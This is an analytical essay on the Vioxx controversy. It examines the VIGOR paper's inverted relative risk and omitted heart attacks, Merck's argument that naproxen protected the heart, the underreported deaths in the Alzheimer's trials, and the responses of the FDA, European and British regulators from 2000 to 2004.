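The VIGOR paper gave the stomach events in detailed tables and a graph, but covered heart attacks in a few sentences, with percentages and no counts. It reported that heart attacks were less common with naproxen than with rofecoxib (0.1 percent against 0.4 percent, a relative risk of 0.2). It did not give the total for serious thrombotic events.

The figure of 0.2 was correct, but the authors had turned the ratio upside down. For stomach events they divided the rate on rofecoxib by the rate on naproxen. For heart attacks they did the opposite:

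stomach events, rofecoxib ÷ naproxen: 2.1 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 0.5

heart attacks, naproxen ÷ rofecoxib: 0.17 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.2

Both results are below 1, but the first favors rofecoxib and the second favors naproxen. A reader who skimmed the abstract could miss the change of direction, and would have to work out that 0.2 meant four or five times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021), finds no reasonable explanation for the reversal. The authors may have chosen it because it suited their view of the result. They wrote of "a reduction" in heart attacks on naproxen, in line with Merck's explanation that naproxen had protected the heart.

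The paper also suggested that the danger was confined to a small group. The 4 percent of patients who should have been on aspirin accounted for 38 percent of the heart attacks. The paper reported that among everyone else the difference between the drugs, 0.2 percent against 0.1 percent, "was not significant". A doctor might reasonably have concluded that rofecoxib was safe for patients without heart disease, or for those who took aspirin if they needed it.

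The evidence for that conclusion was thin even without the missing data. Among patients who did not need aspirin, the published figures corresponded to 9 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The relative risk was 2.25, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 10.02, which did not rule out a difference. When Li looked at all serious thrombotic events, which were more numerous, the risk in these patients was 1.89 times as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen, a statistically significant difference.

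### The three missing heart attacks

Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks that the paper did not report. These occurred after 10 February 2000, the cut-off date for heart problems, but the paper included stomach events for about another month.

Merck submitted the manuscript on 18 May. In a memo dated 5 July, Merck statistician Deborah Shapiro mentioned the three extra heart attacks to Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist and fellow co-author. The journal received two sets of revisions, in July and November, but neither added the three cases, and the paper appeared on 23 November. Thomas Schnitzer, a co-author from Northwestern University, later said that the co-authors outside Merck had learned of the extra heart attacks only after publication.

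The memo surfaced five years later in the lawsuits over Vioxx. In December 2005, Curfman and colleagues published their expression of concern, a formal notice that readers should doubt part of an article. They objected that at least two authors had known about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication, which was ample time to include them. They also reported that someone had deleted data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before Merck submitted it. The editors asked for a correction.

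The omission affected the main figure less than the dispute might suggest. It lowered the relative risk from 5.00 to 4.25 and the share of rofecoxib patients with a heart attack from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. The paper inverted this relative risk and rounded it to one decimal place, so the published figure would have been 0.2 with or without the three cases. Patients on rofecoxib also had heart attacks at a similar rate before and during the excluded weeks, with 0.73 per 100 patient-years recorded before them and about 0.8 during them, as implied by the editors' estimates of patient-years.

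The omission mattered more for the claim about low-risk patients, because all three heart attacks happened to people with no established need for aspirin. Including them raises the count in that group from 9 to 12, against 4 on naproxen, and the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. The editors called the paper's distinction between the two kinds of patient misleading, though by their own calculation the new confidence interval runs from 0.91 to 12.78 and still just includes 1. The paper could still have described the difference as not significant, but a threefold difference so close to the threshold would have reassured far fewer readers.

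The authors refused to correct the paper. In March 2006 they replied that they had followed appropriate principles and that the three heart attacks fell after a cut-off fixed in advance. Schnitzer defended this position in Pharmaceutical Executive's interview *Thought Leader* (2006), arguing that researchers must decide when to stop counting before they see the results and must not change the rules later. He added that four and five times the risk are "essentially the same risk". Schnitzer was then leading trials for NicOx, a French company that had recently made a deal with Merck.

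The rule he cited is a good one because it prevents researchers from choosing the end date that most favors their drug. But this date was "fixed in advance" only in a loose sense, since Merck and Weinblatt agreed on it more than a year into the trial, after the safety board had seen twice as many deaths and serious heart problems on rofecoxib. The editors replied that the date had apparently been chosen late, and that stopping the heart count a month before the stomach count "skewed" the results. Counting benefits for longer than harms tends to make a drug look better in absolute numbers, whatever the reason for the difference. Schnitzer recalled a gap of only about two weeks and said that the safety board had chosen the date, but NPR reported that Merck proposed it and Weinblatt accepted.

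The rule did not require the paper to leave out the later cases either. The paper could have reported 17 heart attacks up to the cut-off and 20 in all. Merck began to use the higher percentage in February 2001, according to a newspaper report reposted by the law firm Beasley Allen (2005). In the same report, Robert Califf, a trial specialist at Duke University, did not think the extra cases changed the interpretation of VIGOR, but he thought that omitting them raised a question of integrity.

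The accusation about deleted data is weaker. It rested on earlier edits preserved on a computer disk that Merck had sent with the manuscript. The edits showed that somebody had replaced the number of heart problems with percentages, which did remove information. The disk also held a blank table headed "cardiovascular events". Schnitzer argued that removing an empty table hid nothing, and Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, confirmed that technicians had recovered no data from it.

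### The journal's own part

The journal's editors could have questioned the inverted ratio, the missing counts and the untested theory about naproxen before publishing them. Berman calls their review lax and adds that the journal later sold 929,000 reprints of the paper, mostly to Merck, for roughly $700,000 to $840,000. He also quotes Curfman's admission that "lax editing" might have helped the authors make misleading claims.

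The editors were slow to act afterwards as well. They had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published them, but assumed the cases had come too late to include. They examined the disk soon after Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, found the edits, and decided not to investigate. They did not contact the authors. They published the expression of concern a year later, after lawyers had questioned Curfman under oath and shown him the memo.

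James Wright, a Canadian drug researcher, told the Canadian medical journal CMAJ that the editors should have reacted in February 2001. His own bulletin had reported the additional cases in January 2002. Five law firms had hired Wright as an expert witness in the Vioxx cases, but Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, also criticised the delay, according to PharmaTimes' *NEJM credibility knocked over Vioxx* (2006). Schnitzer, one of the authors, complained that NEJM gave the lead investigator only a day's notice of the expression of concern, and said it should first have asked her institution to investigate. NEJM answered that it had followed the international guidelines for medical editors.

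Curfman's assumption about late events may explain why he saw no misconduct in 2001. But the journal still left its readers with an incomplete figure for almost five years, when it could have published the new total in a short note without accusing anybody.

### Who was misled

The FDA had the full count of heart attacks before the journal published a partial one, so it did not act on the journal's figures. Merck sent the agency its report on VIGOR in June 2000 and on 13 October, six weeks before the paper appeared, told it about the three additional heart attacks. Li's review, finished that December, found "clear evidence" that patients on 50 mg of rofecoxib had a higher risk of serious cardiovascular events than those on naproxen. In February 2001 the agency put the data on its website before its outside advisers met to discuss them.

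Most doctors did not read FDA briefing documents. Those who relied on the journal saw a heart attack rate of 0.4 percent, an inverted ratio and a reassuring sentence about low-risk patients. According to Beasley Allen's repost, Merck sent a reprint of the paper and a four-page letter summarising it to doctors who asked for more information in the summer of 2001. The updated figure of 0.5 percent was on the last page.

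## Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart

Patients on rofecoxib in VIGOR had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. Merck argued that naproxen prevented heart attacks much as aspirin does, and that rofecoxib did not change patients' risk. Merck had good evidence that naproxen acts on platelets, but it had no trial showing that the drug prevents heart attacks. For Merck's explanation to be right, naproxen's protective effect also had to be much larger than aspirin's.

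### The case for naproxen

Aspirin prevents clots by disabling the COX-1 in platelets. To protect arteries in this way, a drug has to block thromboxane almost completely and around the clock. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* describes the company's comparison of several drugs, each taken for six days. Diclofenac reduced platelet clumping by less than 40 percent. Ibuprofen reduced it by at least 90 percent at its peak, but the effect faded before the next dose. Naproxen, at the VIGOR dose of 500 mg twice a day, suppressed clumping almost completely throughout, about as well as aspirin did in a separate study. Rofecoxib had no more effect than a placebo.

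Naproxen also made people bleed more easily. It lengthened bleeding time by about 79 percent, which is within the usual range for aspirin. In VIGOR, bruising was about twice as common on naproxen as on rofecoxib, and nosebleeds were 3.5 times as common.

Since nobody had tested whether naproxen prevented heart attacks, Merck pointed to two other NSAIDs with strong effects on platelets. In a trial of 464 patients just treated for a heart attack, flurbiprofen cut the risk of another by 71 percent compared with placebo. Indobufen reduced strokes and other serious clots by 65 percent in patients with heart disease. These results made it plausible that naproxen protected the heart, though the patients were at far higher risk than those in VIGOR.

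Merck's other argument relied on comparisons with a placebo rather than naproxen. If rofecoxib caused heart attacks, patients taking it should have more of them than patients taking a placebo. The company was running two placebo-controlled trials in older people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems. By September 2000, 32 of 1,041 patients on rofecoxib and 40 of 1,050 on placebo had had a serious thrombotic event, a relative risk of 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35). There were 9 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo, which by the approximation introduced earlier gives a relative risk of 0.8, with an interval from about 0.3 to 1.9.

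This was Merck's best evidence. Taken at face value, it rules out anything like a fivefold increase in heart attacks. But these patients took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, half the dose used in VIGOR, and Merck's outside panels had so far judged few of the events.

Merck looked for an effect of dose and reported no evidence of one. In the trials that included both doses, 6 patients had a heart attack, stroke or vascular death in 928 patient-years on 25 mg, and 11 did in 846 patient-years on 50 mg. The rate was twice as high on the larger dose (confidence interval for the ratio about 0.7 to 5.4). A similar comparison of 12.5 mg with 25 mg found a lower rate on the larger dose. With so few events, Merck could not tell whether dose mattered, so the results at 25 mg were weak evidence about the safety of 50 mg.

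### How much naproxen would have had to prevent

Suppose rofecoxib had no effect on the heart. Naproxen must then account for the whole fivefold difference:

required protection: 1 − 1/5 = 80 percent

If naproxen prevented only a quarter of heart attacks, most of the difference remains:

unexplained ratio: 5 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.75

A reduction of a quarter is realistic. Merck's document cites a large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials) in which aspirin and similar drugs reduced heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths by 25 percent. Berman cites four trials in which aspirin reduced heart attacks by 30 percent and all cardiovascular events by 15 percent in people without known heart disease.

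VIGOR's ratio of 5 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.68 to 20.13. If the true ratio was 1.68, naproxen needed to prevent only about 40 percent of heart attacks to explain the whole difference. The table applies several levels of protection to the whole interval, treating each level as if known exactly.

| Heart attacks prevented by naproxen | Where the figure comes from | Ratio left for rofecoxib to explain (95% interval) |
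|---|---|---|
| 14% | Later observational studies of naproxen | 4.3 (1.4 to 17) |
| 25% | Antiplatelet drugs, all serious vascular events | 3.75 (1.3 to 15) |
| 30% | Aspirin, heart attacks only | 3.5 (1.2 to 14) |
| 56% | Aspirin, in people with the most inflammation | 2.2 (0.7 to 8.9) |
| 80% | Needed to explain the full ratio | 1.0 (0.3 to 4.0) |

If naproxen protected the heart about as well as aspirin usually does, the confidence interval stays above 1 and rofecoxib still looks harmful. Merck's best reply relies on the Physicians' Health Study, a large aspirin trial in which the benefit ranged from 14 percent among participants with the lowest levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, to 56 percent among those with the highest. VIGOR's patients all had rheumatoid arthritis, which tends to raise that marker. If naproxen reduced their risk by 56 percent, chance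 could explain the rest of the gap between the two drugs. But this explanation requires naproxen to have matched aspirin's best subgroup result, and it still leaves a twofold difference in risk to be explained by chance.

Merck's own comparison used a broader outcome that combined heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths. The rate in VIGOR was 49 percent lower on naproxen than on rofecoxib, with a confidence interval from 9 to 71 percent. Merck considered this consistent with an aspirin-like reduction of 25 percent, which lies inside the interval. It was, but the interval is wide enough that the result is also consistent with substantial harm from rofecoxib. If naproxen prevented 25 percent of these events, the best estimate is that rofecoxib still raised the risk to about 1.5 times normal.

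Another objection is that naproxen also blocks COX-2 and so lowers prostacyclin, whereas low-dose aspirin has little effect on it. Naproxen could therefore match aspirin's effect on platelets and still protect the heart less.

One criticism of Merck's explanation rests on a misread graph. Berman argues that naproxen cannot have protected anyone, because heart problems in the naproxen group also increased as the trial went on. But the graph shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall even if a drug works well.

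Later research found at most a modest benefit. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, pooled observational studies and estimated that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14 percent. Karha and Topol (2004), in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, describe the protection found among Medicaid patients in Tennessee as mild. Merck replied that patients outside trials often take lower doses and take them irregularly.

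Merck found more support in TARGET, a trial of over 18,000 patients that compared another COX-2 inhibitor, lumiracoxib, with naproxen and with ibuprofen. Patients on lumiracoxib had 1.46 times the risk of those on naproxen (0.89 to 2.37) but 0.76 times the risk of those on ibuprofen (0.41 to 1.40). Both results could be due to chance. Like VIGOR, TARGET also had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen lowered the risk or the COX-2 inhibitor raised it.

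One trial, called ADAPT, did compare naproxen with placebo, to see whether it could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In a 2006 paper on the trial's heart and stroke results, the ADAPT Research Group reported about 1.6 times as many cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and related events on naproxen as on placebo. This result does not support an 80 percent reduction. However, the dose was less than half of VIGOR's and the organisers stopped treatment early, so the trial does not settle what naproxen did in VIGOR.

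Merck may still have been partly right about naproxen. The APPROVe trial later found that rofecoxib roughly doubled serious thrombotic events compared with placebo. In VIGOR, the ratio of these events between rofecoxib and naproxen was 2.37. If rofecoxib doubled the risk there too, naproxen needed to prevent only about 16 percent of events to produce that ratio, which is close to aspirin's measured effect. This is only a rough check, because the two trials used different doses and different kinds of patient, but it suggests that VIGOR's result combined harm from rofecoxib, a little protection from naproxen and some bad luck in the count of heart attacks.

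Even if Merck was right, patients who switched from naproxen to rofecoxib would have lost a large heart benefit. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's explanation. She concluded that "naproxen would be the preferred drug" for heart safety, whatever the mechanism.

### Merck's pooled analysis

Merck's fullest statistical case appeared in *Circulation* in November 2001. *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib*, by Konstam, Weir and colleagues, combined 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients. The main outcome was heart attack, stroke or death from vascular, bleeding or unknown causes. The relative risk on rofecoxib was 0.84 compared with placebo (0.51 to 1.38), 0.79 compared with older NSAIDs other than naproxen (0.40 to 1.55), and 1.69 compared with naproxen (1.07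 to 2.69). Konstam and colleagues concluded that naproxen's effect on platelets was the likely reason for the difference.

Rofecoxib did worse only when the comparison drug was naproxen, but the paper contained less new evidence than its size suggests. According to the figures in Merck's own document, VIGOR supplied nearly two thirds of the patient-years in the comparison with naproxen, and the two Alzheimer's trials supplied about three fifths of those in the comparison with placebo. The paper therefore mostly compared a trial of 50 mg against naproxen with two trials of 25 mg against placebo, so pooling the trials could not show whether the comparison drug or the dose made the difference.

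Five of the seven authors worked for Merck. The other two, Marvin Konstam and Matthew Weir, were academics. According to Berman, a Merck employee sent them a finished manuscript in July 2001 that was virtually identical to the published version. Konstam denies that he did too little to count as an author.

In August, Briggs Morrison, the Merck scientist who had worried about clots in 1997, criticised an analysis of data pooled from several groups of patients. The timing suggests he meant this one. He objected that the company was fitting the data to a hypothesis, and called this "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

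### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck relied on the Alzheimer's trials to show that rofecoxib was safe for the heart, but more patients were dying on rofecoxib than on placebo. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew. Kronmal had analysed the data for a lawyer who was suing Merck.

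One trial, Protocol 091, tested whether rofecoxib slowed Alzheimer's disease in 692 patients. The other, Protocol 078, tested whether it prevented the disease in 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment. On 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician combined the deaths in both and found a threefold increase on rofecoxib. Three months later, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with different counts:

| | Deaths on rofecoxib | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
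|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 1.7 (0.9 to 3.1) |

The figure in the first row is Merck's own hazard ratio, adjusted for age and sex. A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk but takes account of when people died. The relative risk in the second row is calculated from the counts with the usual approximation.

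The counts differ mainly because Merck used different rules. The internal analysis was by intention to treat, which counts every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop taking the drug. For Protocol 078, the report to the FDA counted only deaths during treatment or linked to the two weeks after it. That method can hide harm because it leaves out patients who become ill from a drug, stop taking it and die a month later. For Protocol 091, the report used a third rule, which included deaths in the three months after the trial and raised the placebo deaths from 3 to 8. Merck told the FDA that the deaths did not show a specific increased risk.

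The FDA noticed an excess of deaths even in the figures it received. In December 2001 it asked whether the trial's safety board and ethics committees knew about the deaths. Merck answered that Protocol 078 had no safety board, and that it had not informed the ethics committees because it saw no safety issue. Merck described the differences as "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died.

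Kronmal's analysis of the complete data found 57 deaths in the rofecoxib group and 29 in the placebo group. Heart disease caused 21 of the deaths in the rofecoxib group and 6 in the placebo group. Merck objects that it had follow-up for fewer than half of the patients who stopped treatment in Protocol 078, and that it tracked those from the rofecoxib group for longer. Many of the deaths among those rofecoxib patients came almost a year or more after the last dose, which makes the drug a less likely cause. These objections to the final count are reasonable, but Merck concedes in its 2005 document that deaths during treatment were also significantly more common on rofecoxib, at 36 against 19, so the excess did not depend on the disputed follow-up.

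A simple clotting theory does not fully explain the deaths either. Confirmed thrombotic events were equally common in the two groups by the end, and deaths from causes other than heart disease and cancer also doubled. Merck took the mixture of causes as a sign that the increase was due to chance. Even so, an unexplained threefold increase in deaths was a strong reason not to present these trials as proof of safety.

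The paper by Konstam and colleagues appeared seven months after the internal analysis and used data from the same two trials, but did not report total deaths. Merck said the accusations were "false, misleading" or lacked context, according to American Medical News (2008), and maintained that it had provided complete mortality data. Psaty and Kronmal found that the FDA received the intention-to-treat figures only in 2003, and without detailed analysis.

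### What Merck's scientists wrote to one another

Berman quotes several messages that became public through the lawsuits. In one, dated 9 March 2000, Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's research laboratories, wrote that the cardiovascular events in VIGOR were "clearly there" and "mechanism based as we worried it was". He probably meant that blocking COX-2 had caused the harm. A more charitable reading is that rofecoxib merely lacked the protection Merck attributed to naproxen, since not affecting platelets was also part of how rofecoxib worked.

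Four days later, Alise Reicin, who co-wrote the VIGOR paper, sent Scolnick a summary of the 1993 flurbiprofen trial, calling it "the only study I could find" on whether an NSAID might protect the heart. The idea predated VIGOR. According to Merck's 2005 document, papers published by 1995 had suggested that some NSAIDs might protect the heart. But there was little direct evidence for the idea when Merck began to rely on it.

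Scolnick remained unconvinced that naproxen explained all of the difference. In January 2001, shortly before the FDA's advisers met, he wrote to Merck's chief executive that "IT IS IMPOSSIBLE TO PROVE THIS". He could still have believed that naproxen explained part of the difference, but his message was inconsistent with telling doctors that the question was closed.

A trial designed to measure heart attacks could have shown whether this explanation was right. Merck discussed one in 2000, but wrote in an internal document that there was no "compelling marketing need" for it and that the "implied message is not favorable". Scolnick also discussed patenting a version of Vioxx with an added ingredient to stop platelets from clumping, which would have made sense whether Vioxx caused clots or merely failed to prevent them. In November 2002, two years after the VIGOR paper, Reicin mentioned that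 he was interested in testing whether naproxen protected the heart.

Merck argues in its 2005 document that suitable trials were already under way. It says that the Alzheimer's trials and APPROVe were each large enough to reveal a risk as great as the difference seen in VIGOR, and that it announced further heart studies in December 2001. This is a fair defence against the charge that Merck made no attempt to find out. However, Merck had designed both programmes for other purposes, and a drug taken by millions could do great harm even if its risk were much smaller than VIGOR suggested.

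### How the explanation reached doctors

Some doctors read a more cautious version of Merck's explanation in *Current perspective on the cardiovascular effects of coxibs*, published in a medical journal's supplement. Konstam and Weir argued there that existing data did not support a clinically relevant clotting effect, but they also called for more placebo-controlled trials in patients at both high and low risk. Relias Media's *COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Disease*, a commentary for doctors on a critical 2001 review, similarly concluded from the published evidence that the risk was probably no greater than with most standard NSAIDs. Both readings were defensible at the time because the internal analysis of deaths was not public.

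Other papers gave doctors a selective account. Merck employees often wrote manuscripts on rofecoxib and then recruited academics as first authors, according to HealthDay's 2008 summary of an investigation of the company's documents. The reports of the Alzheimer's trials, published in 2004 and 2005, mentioned deaths but included no statistical test of the difference between groups, and both described rofecoxib as well tolerated.

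Merck wrote up the ADVANTAGE trial, which compared 25 mg of rofecoxib with naproxen for 12 weeks in more than 5,500 patients with osteoarthritis. The trial randomised real patients, but Merck's marketing division ran it as a "seeding trial", which recruits doctors as investigators so that they become used to prescribing the drug. In March 1999 a Merck employee acknowledged that it might be a seeding study and added, "LET'S NOT CALL IT THAT". The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, who later called such trials "marketing in the guise of science", published the results in 2003 without knowing the trial's marketing purpose.

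The paper also left out some of the deaths, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010). Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of the Merck paper, said that the first version "was written at Merck, and then it was sent to me for editing" (quoted in McHenry, 2010). Having an outside author did not mean that anyone outside Merck had checked the data. When asked about a woman whose death Merck staff had debated, Lisse replied that he had used the cardiovascular data the company gave him.

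In May 2001, six weeks after its statistician found the excess of deaths, Merck went beyond selective reporting and issued a press release headed "Merck confirms favorable cardiovascular safety profile of Vioxx". That safety was unconfirmed, because it was still an open question whether rofecoxib had caused the heart attacks in VIGOR. The FDA objected to Merck's promotion in a warning letter later that year.

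Berman, drawing on a book by Thomas Nesi, describes a Merck training game called "Dodgeball Vioxx", in which sales representatives practised evading doctors' questions about heart attacks and claiming not to have heard of any. After the VIGOR trial, this claim was false whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

Merck kept to its reading of the trials after the withdrawal. HCPLive reports that in November 2004, Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee that until APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference between rofecoxib and placebo in confirmed heart events. That measure did not include the excess deaths from all causes in the Alzheimer's trials.

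## What each regulator did with the warning, 2000 to 2004

Between 2000 and 2004, the American, European, British, Canadian and Australian authorities all responded to VIGOR by warning doctors about rofecoxib and the heart, mostly by changing the label. None took the drug off the market, and there is no sign that any demanded a trial designed to count heart attacks. Much of their advice was that rofecoxib lacks aspirin's protective effect. That was true, but it drew attention away from the possibility that the drug itself caused heart attacks.

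### The FDA's heart specialist

Merck announced VIGOR's preliminary results in March 2000. It applied to the FDA for a new label that June, and the new label came 22 months later. Li's review, Merck's account and the FDA's chronology all date the application to June 2000, though Berman puts it in 2001.

The FDA's arthritis division asked colleagues who specialised in heart and kidney drugs for a second opinion on the heart attacks. Shari Targum, a medical officer in that group, delivered it on 1 February 2001, a week before the division's outside advisers met. She found that no placebo-controlled trial supported Merck's explanation. She addressed her review to several people, including Maria Lourdes Villalba, who had reviewed the original application. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford professor of medicine, told the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004 that Villalba had concluded in that earlier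 review that only a larger database could answer the safety questions. By the time Targum wrote, VIGOR had provided a larger database, in which rofecoxib did worse.

Singh also testified that the FDA's cardiology reviewer wanted the heart findings in the "Warnings" section of the label. On American labels at the time, the most prominent place for a risk was a boxed warning, followed by "Warnings" and then "Precautions". Putting the findings under "Warnings" would have alerted doctors without requiring anyone to prove why patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks.

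### The advisory committee of February 2001

On 8 February 2001, the FDA presented the evidence to its Arthritis Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. It asked the panel about the wording of the label, the use of low-dose aspirin with Vioxx, the balance between stomach benefit and heart risk, and the need for further studies. Berman, who worked from the transcript, is highly critical of how the panel answered.

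Merck's Alise Reicin told the panel that the risk on rofecoxib was similar to the risk on placebo and on NSAIDs that do not affect platelets. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, saw a clear difference between rofecoxib and naproxen in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. He could not tell whether the rate was very high on rofecoxib or very low on naproxen, but he thought that naproxen's protection explained at least part of the gap. He cited a new trial in which patients on aspirin had heart attacks at about the same rate as VIGOR's patients on naproxen. The acting chairman, Nigel Harris, cautioned that these figures did not "rise to the level of other data" before the panel. He was right to be wary, because similar rates in two trials with different kinds of patient do not show that aspirin and naproxen work equally well.

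Nissen also asked whether Vioxx caused more heart attacks than a placebo and whether low-dose aspirin could cancel the difference. Only a new trial could answer these questions, but the panel did not recommend one. The rheumatologist David Wofsy said that "further studies are always warranted", which was too general for the FDA to act on.

Wofsy and another expert, Byron Cryer, were uneasy about drawing conclusions on the heart from a trial whose main outcome was stomach events. That caution is sound when researchers search through dozens of outcomes, because chance will make one look bad. It deserved less weight here because Merck had set up its panels to judge suspected clots before VIGOR began, and there was a biological reason to expect more clots.

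The panel advised the FDA to add the heart data to the label and modify the stomach warning but not remove it. According to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, the experts wanted doctors to see the heart figures without a conclusion. Nissen urged the agency not to "overstate the issue of risk". Nobody on the panel suggested withdrawing the drug.

Declining to name a cause was reasonable, but failing to ask for a trial that could have identified it is harder to defend. In August 2001, Nissen himself, Eric Topol and Debabrata Mukherjee wrote in an analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that a trial of heart risk was "mandatory", and they urged caution in prescribing COX-2 inhibitors to patients at high risk of heart disease. They relied on trials whose results the FDA already had, including VIGOR.

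Berman also stresses conflicts of interest. Seven of the ten invited experts had declared interests, but the FDA did not reveal what most of these were. A tie to a rival company could have biased an expert against Vioxx, and Cryer, for example, had done paid work on both rofecoxib and celecoxib. Berman also says that the members with financial ties voted in favour of Vioxx, but the newspaper article he cites dates from February 2005 and seems to concern a different panel that met after the withdrawal.

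### The American label of April 2002

In April 2001 the FDA told Merck that the new label was approvable but that the agency first needed updated safety analyses. Merck sent them in July and answered further requests until the end of the year.

In September 2001, the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its promotion of Vioxx. The agency objected that Merck was playing down the heart attacks in VIGOR and presenting the naproxen explanation as established, when rofecoxib might itself promote clots. The FDA had now said publicly that the drug might be harmful, but the letter dealt with Merck's advertising, and the label did not change for another seven months.

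The new label appeared in April 2002. It gave the heart results from VIGOR and the Alzheimer's trials, with a statement that their significance was unknown. It advised caution in patients with ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart muscle's blood supply. The heart information went under "Precautions", not "Warnings". The label also recommended against long-term use of 50 mg a day, the VIGOR dose. Merck gained a modified stomach warning and approval for a new use, rheumatoid arthritis.

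Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, said in PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock* that "we negotiated with Merck, and the label was changed". Singh complained to the senators that a company that disliked the agency's wording could stall, and Berman concludes that Merck eventually got the label it wanted. Merck's resistance explains only part of the delay. The FDA itself asked for several rounds of new analyses, and in December 2001 it was still questioning Merck about the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. For those 22 months, doctors had a label that left out VIGOR's heart attacks.

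Singh also objected to the label's content. He testified that Merck had insisted on including the results of the Alzheimer's trials, which showed no excess of heart attacks. The label did not mention that almost twice as many patients on rofecoxib had died in those trials. It also left out Studies 085 and 090, two smaller trials with less favourable results. Leaving out Study 090 is easier to defend, because it could show little about the heart. Omitting the deaths is more serious, because the FDA had known about the excess since the previous year.

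Bruce Psaty, who later investigated those deaths, asked at the same hearing why Vioxx had no boxed warning. The FDA had put one on hormone treatments for women after a large government-funded trial found that they increased cardiovascular risk. Unlike VIGOR, that trial had a placebo group, so it could show the harm directly. Psaty also cited a study in which 42 percent of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. If that was typical, the label left individual doctors to weigh an unexplained heart risk for a large share of the drug's users.

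The FDA did little more about the heart risk before the withdrawal. It helped pay for a study of health records by David Graham, one of its scientists. Graham testified that he had started the study himself because the agency seemed unlikely to go beyond the label. The FDA also approved rofecoxib for children with rheumatoid arthritis. When Merck withdrew the drug, the FDA was reviewing newer studies to decide whether to change the label again, according to the agency's announcement as relayed by NIHS.

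### The European review

In July 2002, France asked the EU's scientific committee to review rofecoxib and four other COX-2 inhibitors and advise whether to maintain, change, suspend or withdraw their licences. The committee opened the review that month, added questions about severe skin and allergic reactions in October, and finished in November 2003, according to the European Medicines Agency.

Rofecoxib also gained new uses in Europe. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that in July 2001, more than a year after VIGOR ended, Merck obtained a licence for Ceoxx, a rofecoxib product for short-term pain. Valdecoxib, one of the five drugs under review, received its European licence after the review began.

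The committee's conclusions form an annex to a document titled *List of the Names, Pharmaceutical Forms, Strengths of the Medicinal Products*. The committee found "a distinct trend towards a higher overall CV risk" on rofecoxib than on naproxen, especially a higher risk of heart attack. "Trend" understated the finding, because researchers often use the term for a difference that falls short of statistical significance, and VIGOR had found a statistically significant fivefold difference in heart attacks. Comparing all COX-2 inhibitors with conventional NSAIDs, the committee thought there "may be a small safety disadvantage" for the heart.

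The committee was not especially impressed by the benefits either. Rofecoxib relieved pain about as well as older NSAIDs, and the committee saw no significant and consistent stomach benefit over those drugs for COX-2 inhibitors as a class. Rofecoxib seemed better for the stomach than naproxen, but its advantage over diclofenac was smaller.

Despite these findings, the committee judged that the benefits of all five drugs still outweighed their risks. It added warnings but refused to add any new contraindications, the conditions under which a patient should not take a drug at all. This was partly because the legal test does not require a drug to be better than the alternatives.

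The advice on heart patients is the hardest to reconcile with the committee's own findings. Under the new warning, doctors were to keep such patients on aspirin, or consider starting it, because rofecoxib does not act on platelets. But patients who took rofecoxib with low-dose aspirin developed more ulcers than those who took aspirin alone. The committee also had no evidence that a COX-2 inhibitor with aspirin was easier on the stomach than an older NSAID with aspirin. A heart patient who followed the advice might therefore accept some extra heart risk and get no stomach benefit. That was a good argument for contraindicating the drug in people with ischaemic heart disease, but the committee only told doctors to be cautious and to consider stopping the drug if the patient's condition worsened.

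### Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia

Britain had carried out the original assessment on which other EU countries relied. Its Committee on Safety of Medicines reviewed the COX-2 inhibitors several times from 2000 onwards, as new evidence on heart risk emerged. On the day of the withdrawal, the committee's chairman, Gordon Duff, summarised its position in a letter to doctors, which NIHS relayed in Japanese. The committee believed these drugs lacked the protective effect of some older NSAIDs, such as naproxen, because they did not act on platelets. It did not consider any further clotting risk established, but it had revised the label and the patient leaflet because one was possible.

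The British committee treated naproxen's protective effect as the accepted view, although no trial had shown it, and treated harm from rofecoxib as unproven. None of the other regulators came as close to adopting Merck's explanation.

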